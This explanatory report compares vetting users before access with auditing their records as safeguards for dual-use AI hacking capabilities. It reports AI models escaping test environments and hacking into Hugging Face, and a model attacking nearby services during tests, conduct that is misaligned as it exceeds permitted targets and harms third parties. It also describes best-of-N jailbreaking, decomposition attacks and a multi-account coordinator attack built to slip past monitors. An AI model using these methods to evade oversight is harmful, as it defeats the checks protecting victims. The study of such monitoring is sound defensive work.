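# Vetting users before access versus auditing their use afterwards as safeguards for dual-use AI cyber capabilities

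## What are the two safeguards, and what are they meant to prevent?

AI models can now find security flaws in software and write programs that attack them. Security teams want to use this skill to repair their systems before anyone breaks in, while criminals and hostile states want to use it to break in. A provider (the company that runs a model and decides who may use it) has two main ways to serve the security teams without also serving the attackers. It can vet users by checking their identity, affiliation and purpose before granting access, or audit them by recording what they do with the model and examining the records afterwards for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both do some of each, and how much providers should rely on each is an open question.

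Both safeguards exist because a request seldom shows what kind of person made it. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its vetting program, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who means to patch a program or from someone looking for a way into it. The wording and the right answer are the same in both cases, and nothing in the request proves that the code belongs to the user. OpenAI wrote that, for this reason, restrictions on harmful requests have tended to get in the way of people acting in good faith.

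### One flaw, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner never intended. For example, an online shop might email customers password-reset links that end in numbers issued in order, which would let someone guess a stranger's link. An exploit is a program or procedure that takes advantage of the mistake, such as a short script that requests a reset on somebody else's account, works out the number and sets a new password. A thief would run the same script as a security firm hired by the shop to try the attack and report back. The firm's work is called a penetration test, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) defines as simulating a cyberattack to learn how vulnerabilities might be exploited.

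The ability to write that script is a dual-use cyber capability, meaning it serves both defense and attack. A provider cannot separate the two uses by letting models find flaws but never exploit them, because defenders write exploits too. They do it to prove that a suspected flaw is real and later to check that the repair works. In the shop's case, a plain description of the flaw already contains most of the exploit.

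Until recently, the scarcity of skilled attackers gave software some protection. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that many flaws survived for years because only a few experts could find and exploit them. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had by then found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control of the machine. Someone with access to such a model needs much less expertise, so access to the model now needs to be guarded.

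Misuse is a narrower category than "attack" and a wider one than "crime". OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy treats dual-use work as abuse when the user has malicious intent, has no authorization, or goes beyond the authorization given. A student who tries the script on a real shop out of curiosity is misusing the model, and so is a hired tester who moves on from the shop's website to its payment supplier's. The script is the same in every case, so whether its use is abuse depends on the user's intent and the target owner's permission. A few activities are prohibited for all users, so a provider doesn't need to know who is asking. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), even vetted users may not carry out mass destruction of data, extortion or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

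### Where each safeguard acts

Misuse of a model has five stages: application, request, answer, use of the answer, and harm. The thief opens an account, asks for the script, receives it and runs it against the shop, and then customers lose their accounts. Vetting happens at the application stage, and auditing begins after the model has answered. Another safeguard, real-time blocking, can operate between the request and the answer, with automated systems refusing or interrupting a request as the user makes it.

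Real-time blocking has two layers. Providers train the model to decline some requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen the traffic and cut off what looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that separates the effects of the two layers, using requests for advanced attack techniques, such as ways to bypass a login. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests. With the screening lifted, as it is for vetted defenders, the same model completed 2.0%, because its training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test covered only the most sensitive kind of request, so it does not show that the screening is redundant. OpenAI acknowledged that the screening does block legitimate defenders doing other security work.

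Unlike vetting, blocking is based on the request rather than the user, and it applies to everyone, including people the provider knows nothing about. Unlike auditing, it requires a decision within moments, before the answer goes out. The same classifier can be used to block, by withholding the answer, or to audit, by letting the answer through and logging an alert for an analyst to read later. Vetting and blocking are usually used together, since much of what a vetted user gains is that fewer of their requests are blocked.

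How much harm auditing can prevent depends on how much time passes between the model's answer and the harm. If the thief runs the script within a minute, the analyst who reads the log the next morning can close the thief's account and warn the shop, but the thief already has the customers' accounts. Auditing can prevent more of the harm from a longer operation. OpenAI noted in February that models can work alone for hours or even days. An attack that long takes many requests and answers, and an analyst who catches the early ones can cut off the rest.

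Neither safeguard applies to a model that the provider does not run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and use it without applying for access or leaving a record for anyone to audit. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it expected cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

### What the provider learns, and how it can go wrong

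Either safeguard can mistakenly stop legitimate users or miss malicious ones. Which mistakes a provider makes depends largely on the information it has.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What the provider observes | Stopping the innocent | Missing the guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | At the application | Identity, affiliation, stated purpose | False rejection: the provider turns away a legitimate applicant | The provider admits someone who lies, who later changes aims, or whose account a thief takes over |
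| Real-time blocking | Between request and answer | The request and its immediate context | The system refuses a legitimate task | The model answers a malicious request that looks ordinary |
| Auditing | After the answer | Prompts, answers and the model's actions over time | False alarm: the provider flags legitimate use as misuse | The provider overlooks misuse, or finds it after the harm |

A provider that vets users learns who they are and how they promise to use the model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that these facts matter because risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. OpenAI proposed to establish them through identity checks and "KYC" (know-your-customer), a term from banking. But the promise is about future use, and when a security firm applies for access, nobody can observe what its staff will ask for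 in six months.

A provider that audits use can see what users do but little else about them. In the shop's case, the log would show a user asking for a script that guesses reset links and a model supplying it. The log would be the same for a hired tester and a thief. Only the tester has a contract with the shop, and the provider has no copy of it. This is the best reason to think that each safeguard makes the other more useful. An analyst who knows from vetting that the account belongs to a security firm can ask the firm for the contract, but has nobody to ask if the account is anonymous. Auditing also helps vetting, because conduct can contradict a stated purpose. If a firm applied for access to review its own code and then spends a week probing a hospital, the provider has reason to re-examine the firm.

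Auditing also requires records. Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI warned that it might limit ZDR for its more permissive models, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform and OpenAI can see less about who is using them and why. Anthropic generally requires data retention for its vetting program, with some exemptions.

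With the same facts, a provider can usually miss fewer of the guilty only by stopping more of the innocent, and vice versa. Anthropic chose to stop more of the innocent when it released its general model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work away from the model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). A week earlier, Anthropic had described the difficulty of making safeguards both "strong and precise enough". A safeguard with both qualities misses few of the guilty and stops few of the innocent. Anthropic had also written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of its most capable cyber models. To reduce both errors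 at once, a provider needs better facts, and collecting them takes effort and requires users to give up some privacy.

A model can also cause harm that no user intended. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped their closed test environments and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that OpenAI has since trained its newest cyber model to stay within the targets a user sets, and has added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. Vetting does little to prevent such incidents, since an honest and competent security team can set one off by accident. Records of what the model did are useful whether the user or the model is at fault.

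### How access came to be restricted

Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its models to handle cyber requests more cautiously. It had no program for vetting defenders until February 5, 2026, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get past some safeguards, and teams that needed a more permissive model could request an invitation.

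Anthropic went further on April 7, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. A week later, OpenAI expanded its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and reserved a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for customers in the highest tiers. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In Axios' view, both companies were doing something very close to that by June. By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

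On June 2 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, restricting access gives defenders little more than a head start. Anthropic later described the program similarly in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), as time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

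The US government imposed the next restriction on June 12, when it directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A provider can establish users' nationality by vetting them but not by reading a log of their prompts, and one that has never checked it can obey such an order only by shutting everyone out. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said that developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls on the nationality of users.

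By August 21 Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again, partly through Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Claude Security customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches from the model but cannot prompt it, which avoids the need to vet them. OpenAI had reorganized its program on August 10 into two access tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for those whose authorized work includes building exploits. Anthropic followed on October 6 with three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved the Glasswing members into the most permissive one. Anthropic's generally available models continued to block most cyber work. On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers and, as Johnson reported, tightened both identity requirements and monitoring.

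In early December 2026, OpenAI's access tiers differ mainly in which models they cover, while Anthropic's differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Daybreak Red members get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further, separate approval. Anthropic offers the same models to all three of its tiers, including its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

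## How does a provider vet people before granting access?

A provider can't directly find out whether an applicant will attack anyone, so it checks who they are, whether their company exists, what security work they have done, what they will promise in writing and how well they protect their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both run these checks, though not always in the same order, and both require more as the work they permit gets more dangerous.

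### Identity and organization

An individual who applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, not a photocopy, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. OpenAI also verifies individuals and admits nobody under 18. A genuine document and a matching face make it likely that applicants are who they claim to be, but they don't show intent, since the thief who wants the online shop's customer accounts may well have a valid passport.

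An identity check is still useful even if it cannot distinguish honest applicants from dishonest ones, mainly because it makes users traceable later. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) put the cost of a commercial check at under $2 per user and gave two reasons to run one: investigators have a trail to follow after an incident, and people who know they can be traced may be deterred from misuse.

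Organizations must also prove that they exist. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a business registration number, plus the ID of the person applying, who must be an owner or administrator of the organization's account. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organization applying to OpenAI first fills in an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the organization's contact to ask them to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate counterpart of KYC. OpenAI then runs its own suitability checks and decides which tier the organization may have.

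Registration shows that a legal entity exists, and the account rules make it likely that the applicant acts for it. But in many countries anyone can register a company in a few days for a small fee, and a long-established company may do no security work.

### Evidence and promises

For its basic tier, Anthropic asks applicants only to describe their security work. For Red Team Access it requires proof, which varies with the type of applicant. An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to test them, must show that the employer has a real security program. The employer can qualify with either a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a bug bounty program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least 12 months. The team must also name its lead and show its skill through certifications, public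 research or a redacted test report.

A penetration-testing firm needs only one of the following: a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST; full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalog, the public register of known software vulnerabilities; or a recent credit in that catalog for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

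A person's record of security work is the most informative thing to check, because it takes much longer to fake than a company registration. But it only measures competence and standing. A skilled criminal could pass a certification exam or earn a CVE credit, and some capable, honest testers have no such credentials.

OpenAI describes its criteria in more general terms. It weighs identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because that last criterion concerns usefulness to others rather than honesty, a firm that protects hundreds of clients could rank above an equally trustworthy one that protects only itself. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee admission.

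Applicants also make attestations, formal statements that the provider mostly takes on trust. Anthropic has in-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's users must agree to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Attestations are the only check that covers authorization, which often determines whether an attack counts as abuse. They are also the hardest check for a provider to verify, since the permission for next month's test may not exist yet. They do simplify later disputes, because if a firm tests a system without permission, the provider only has to show that the firm broke its word, not what it intended.

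### Account security

A provider vets a person once, but anyone who later logs in to that person's account gets the same access. Providers therefore require vetted users to protect their accounts with stronger security than usual.

Anthropic requires even basic-tier organizations to attest that they use multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model, and old keys that their owners have forgotten are valuable to thieves. From December 15, 2026, basic-tier users will also need a login method that a fake website can't capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. Red Team applicants must also attest that their staff use company accounts on devices the organization controls, and that the organization restricts outgoing network traffic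 and carries out background checks.

OpenAI requires individuals to own a hardware security key, a device that stores a login credential and prevents anyone from copying it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. OpenAI checks each key's model when a user registers it and currently rejects two named models. It also disables passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. Organizations in Daybreak Red must route logins through a single company-controlled system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses approved in advance.

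All this makes it much harder for an outsider to take over a vetted account, but it does little to stop an employee who decides to attack someone, because they already have the right key, laptop and network.

### The access tiers

An applicant who passes is assigned to a tier. The table shows the tiers as of December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | Main evidence | Approved users | Target decision time |
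|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, description of work | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | Also proof of testing work and stricter security attestations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
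| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Also authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Up to 25 | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity or business check, intended use; hardware key for individuals | Not stated | Not stated |
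| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval, stronger verification | Not stated | Not stated |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government review every application together. A company does not qualify just because it runs a power grid, and Anthropic expects most such companies to need only Defense Access.

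The limits of 75 and 25 users restrict how many people an organization can add without Anthropic vetting them. Anthropic checks the organization and the person who applies, and the organization's administrator then adds the others without a new application. In the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts toward the limit, and an organization that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

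*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI requires an extra approval step for GPT-6 Cyber out of concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI rates the model Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its risk framework and one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers over the following weeks and was setting up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

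Approval alone usually doesn't activate the access at either provider. In most organizations, an administrator must first turn it on for particular people or projects, and OpenAI also requires users of Codex, its coding tool, to turn it on before making a request. An approved organization can therefore keep most of its staff and ordinary traffic under the standard safeguards.

Both companies also limit approved users to their own internal security work by default. If a vetted firm let its customers prompt the model, people nobody had checked would gain access. Anthropic allows two exceptions, each of which needs its own approval. In a managed service, the firm's staff use the model and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not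 yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. OpenAI lets firms serve customers through a partner program, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner, not the customer, has access to the model.

Google did something similar in September, when it gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, Riley reported. Giving defenders a head start requires some way of choosing them, but it differs from a standing program in which people apply for a defined level of access.

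### Review and withdrawal

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs records to detect such activity, so this part of vetting depends on auditing.

Individuals can also lose Daybreak approval for two reasons unrelated to conduct: turning off the extra account security or no longer having a qualifying hardware key. To regain access, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and pass another review.

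The checks can also fail because of a provider's mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked those users to apply again under the current requirements. It apologized and said the error was its own, but did not promise to readmit them.

### A small firm's application

Suppose the security firm hired by the online shop has six employees. It has been in business for three years and has no accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE credit. It wants to use Claude to attack the shop's website, with the shop's permission, so it needs Red Team Access.

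If the firm uses Claude on a Team plan, it can get only Defense Access, so the owner first opens an account in Anthropic's developer console and applies from there. She submits her own ID and the company's registration details, describes what the firm does, and attests to the security controls. The controls may be the most expensive part of the process for a company of six, which might never have managed its employees' laptops or restricted its outgoing traffic.

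Because the firm has none of the usual credentials, Anthropic requires four other things, and the firm must have them all:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, such as the OSCP
- evidence of client work in the past year, such as a customer's reference or a test report with the confidential parts removed

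The firm could have submitted a single recent CVE credit in its own name instead of everything on the list. The list is a sensible substitute for a credential because someone setting up a front company would have to wait a year, recruit or train two certified testers, and find or forge a client. A patient, well-funded group could do all of that, but a thief who wants the shop's customer accounts this week could not. The provider may still refuse a firm that meets the requirements.

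The owner applies on Monday, December 7. If Anthropic meets its targets, the firm could have Defense Access by Wednesday, since Anthropic grants a lower tier to applicants who qualify for it while considering them for the higher one. The target date for Red Team Access would be December 21, but Anthropic says these reviews are taking longer because of high demand. If Anthropic turns the firm down, the owner can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

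Even Red Team Access would not let the firm test the shop's website, because the shop is a client. The firm also needs approval to offer a managed service, which it can apply for once Anthropic has approved it for a tier. It has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer has to sign off. The target time for approval is about a week.

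After vetting, Anthropic knows that the firm has existed for at least a year, that two of its testers have passed demanding exams, and that somebody recently paid for its work or vouched for it. But none of the listed evidence shows whether this particular shop agreed to this test, and the test report may come from a job that ended last spring.

### What unvetted users cannot get

In an August 2026 test, OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced attack requests at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests without vetting and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. In Daybreak Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained the newer model partly because security researchers complained that the older one kept refusing requests.

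Blue changes so little here because it lifts only the screening and leaves the model's own refusals in place. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies, which can let an attacker into the owner's accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with the screening on and with it off, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

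A Blue user reviewing code or investigating a break-in makes different requests, so the half-point difference shows only that Blue does not provide an easy route to Red's capabilities.

The figures also measure willingness rather than skill, and the skill gap is much smaller. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 steps. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, an easier test of the same general ability. The newer models show a similar pattern. Riley reported that Irregular, an AI security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is based on, except on long, multi-step tasks. The general models therefore already have much of the skill that vetting is meant to guard, and their training and the screening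 hold it back. Anyone who gets around both gets much of the benefit of Red without applying.

Riley's November numbers for GPT-6 Cyber measure a different kind of failure. OpenAI gave the model a hard assignment, surrounded it with services that were easy to break into, and counted how often it attacked one of them. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none after OpenAI added safety instructions. This is good for clients whose neighboring systems might otherwise be hit by accident, but it does not update the completion rates.

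The contrast has become sharper for Blue members since August, because OpenAI applies the same standard safeguards to them as to everyone else on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models. A Blue member who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members.

### The case for vetting

Supporters of vetting start from the harm of going without it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. A provider that knows nothing about its users has to treat them all alike. If it refuses them all, defenders may lose more than attackers, because a criminal can turn to an open-weight or stolen model, while a hospital's security team may have to use products the hospital has approved.

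This reasoning has led to a strategy called differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Its advocates want providers to promote weaker capabilities to everybody, manage access to stronger ones and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. When deciding which defenders to admit, they consider how much other people depend on each one and whether it can keep a powerful tool secure. These criteria often conflict, as with a rural hospital that matters a great deal to its patients but may have almost no security staff. Partner programs and managed services can help by letting a well-protected firm use the model on the hospital's behalf.

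Wybitul's argument is more technical and concerns how to connect a user's credentials to individual answers. His main example is a biology question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone trying to make a virus that escapes immunity. A model can look for clues to the user's purpose in the conversation, but the user can invent those more easily than a credential issued by someone else.

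Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and decide what verification each requires. An identity check might be enough for moderate risks, while the highest would require a professional certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produced it and check whether the user had the right credential. If not, it would refuse and name the missing credential. When the classification was uncertain, it might answer but keep more detailed logs. The aim is partly to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and asks them one at a time. Attackers would need a credential for the sensitive pieces however they worded the questions.

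The two companies have built simpler versions of this. Anthropic offers the same models to all its tiers and adjusts the safeguards around them, which is close to the design Wybitul considered most practical. OpenAI also trains separate models for its highest tier. Wybitul thought that separate models would resist attack best, because the general model would lack the restricted knowledge, but that maintaining dozens of them would be impractical. OpenAI has only a few, but its general models retain much of that knowledge, so it does not get the full protection he had in mind.

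Wybitul's strongest claim is that vetting can help legitimate users without hurting anyone. If a provider requires verification only for requests that it would otherwise refuse, users who decline to verify are no worse off, and those who agree gain access. This holds only if the provider would have refused the same requests without a vetting program. Once a provider has a verification process, it can more easily justify requiring it for more requests, and people without credentials then lose access they would otherwise have had. The claim also assumes that verification is strict enough to keep out nearly all attackers. Wybitul proposed a framework but did not test it.

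He accepted that users are inconvenienced when a provider starts asking for credentials before answering requests it used to answer freely. He thought the inconvenience would be small in biology, where by his estimate only about 0.85% of queries would be affected even if every question related to pathogens required verification. The share would probably be much higher in cybersecurity, because many people use AI models to write software and much ordinary programming involves security.

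The proposal also solves only half of the problem it addresses. Wybitul wrote that the harmfulness of an ambiguous request depends on who made it and for what purpose. Credentials are good evidence of who is asking but only indirect evidence of purpose, which can differ from one request to the next. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organizations, OpenAI cautions that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards. A certified tester with a hardware key and a clean background check can still use the model against a business that never hired her, and the provider is most likely to notice from the record of her requests.

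## How does a provider find misuse in its records?

A large provider has too many customer conversations for its staff to read them all, so auditing mostly means choosing which few to read. Software records each session (one conversation, or one run of a model working alone) and scores how suspicious it looks. It then groups sessions that may belong to the same effort and passes the most worrying ones to a stronger model or a person. If the reviewer confirms misuse, the provider can warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or report the case to the authorities and the victims.

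### From record to flag

A provider's records depend on the model and the customer. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans. Since June 9, 2026, it has also required 30 days of retention from businesses that use its Mythos-class models, even if they previously had zero data retention (ZDR). It has since exempted some of these businesses. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

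The first round of scoring covers every record, so it has to use little compute, and it makes mistakes as a result. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, among other tools. When they flag an exchange, trained staff read it with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behavior. The staff can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or decide that the user broke the rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process mainly for threats of violence. The company involves people because software can pick up a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent, and this reason applies equally to hacking.

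If the online shop's hired tester set off a flag, for example, a reviewer who looked at the account's earlier use might find that the user had spent the previous week writing up test results for other clients. That would be a reason to ask the user about the flagged activity before banning the account.

Some investigations start with a tip from outside the provider. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists tips from intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. A tip usually identifies a person or group, and investigators still need the records to find out what that person or group did with the model.

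### Why old sessions matter

Suppose the thief splits the attack on the shop into three sessions. In the first, the model explains how password-reset links usually work. In the second, it writes a program that requests numbered web pages in order, and in the third, a program that fills in a form. Web developers ask for all of these things, so a provider that monitors one session at a time has no good reason to flag any of them. Someone has to read all three together to see the attack, and by then the first may be a week old. The provider can't keep only the sessions that will matter later, because the first one looks no different from a developer's when it takes place.

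Repeated attempts to get around a model's refusals can also be hard to recognize from a single request. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. The attempt is unmistakable in the full series, even though each variation may look like a clumsy question on its own. Anthropic also gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that its classifiers can detect only across many requests.

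Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or API key against that customer's own systems, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's report on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

Anthropic concluded in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it isn't enough to analyze each interaction separately and then discard it immediately. OpenAI agrees that some serious risks appear only across multiple interactions. It acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for zero-data-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually.

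Both companies have designed systems that store the data without giving their own staff access to it. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records can be stored in the customer's cloud account while Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of recent traffic. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August, also looks for patterns across related interactions, using content that the customer stores or that OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys. Both systems require someone to keep old sessions, but it need not be the provider, and who may read them is largely a question of privacy.

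### Grouping similar conversations

Once the provider has the old sessions, it has to work out which ones belong together. An attacker can open several accounts, so grouping sessions by account may not be enough. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups conversations by content instead, which doesn't require knowing that two accounts belong to the same person.

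The monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. **Scoring.** A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far and rates how suspicious they are, from 0 to 1. A standard monitor does only this.
2. **Embedding.** Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Clustering.** The monitor compares the new embedding with the average embedding of each existing group, or cluster. If even the closest one is too different, it starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it adds the conversation to the closest cluster and updates the average.
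4. **Escalation.** If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

Clustering makes the method fast enough for live traffic. Regrouping N stored conversations from scratch takes a number of comparisons that grows with N², while comparing a new request with the averages of M clusters takes only M. For example, if 27,000 conversations had formed 500 clusters, the monitor would make 500 comparisons for each new request, whereas comparing every pair of conversations would take about 364 million.

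A request can reach the escalation step even if it looks harmless, because the monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. It also requires a minimum number of conversations that are individually somewhat suspicious. If a single conversation needed a score of 0.8 to trigger a review, three related conversations that scored 0.4 each would not trigger one separately, but their total of 1.2 might. The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one.

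To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack that spreads one hacking task over many accounts. A coordinating model is given the goal and sends other models narrow assignments described as ordinary engineering. The coordinator was a weak open-weight model that could solve none of the difficult security exercises alone. With GPT-5.2 doing the assignments, it solved between 37% and 40%. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit of a stronger, monitored model without revealing the goal to it. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught only about a fifth of these attacks, but essentially all attacks that split the task within a single conversation.

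In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among records of ordinary coding and web tasks, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for every malicious one. At the higher ratio, 272 malicious conversations would be mixed with 27,200 benign ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with fresh benign samples. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

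| Benign conversations per malicious one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

When benign traffic outnumbered attack traffic by a hundred to one, the clustering monitor caught about 85% of campaigns with fewer than half as many false alarms as the standard monitor. It refused 4.3% of benign conversations at that catch rate, up from roughly 3% at ten to one. Brown and colleagues found that its advantage over the standard monitor narrows as benign traffic grows very large, because the fragments of an attack become harder to pick out. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of either test, so most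 flags could be false alarms even at these rates.

The benign records also came from ordinary programming and web use, and the test policy treated hacking exercises as forbidden. The false-alarm rates therefore show how often the monitor would interrupt a typical programmer. It would probably interrupt a penetration tester much more often, and the instructions to the reviewing model include the caveat that the policy "can over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work". But both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a newer one might judge better.

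### Time to detection

A monitor can catch most campaigns and still prevent little harm if it catches them late. Brown and colleagues therefore measured time to detection as well as the share of campaigns caught. Time to detection is the number of steps an attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. It is zero if the monitor refuses the first harmful step, and the attack's full length if the monitor misses the campaign entirely.

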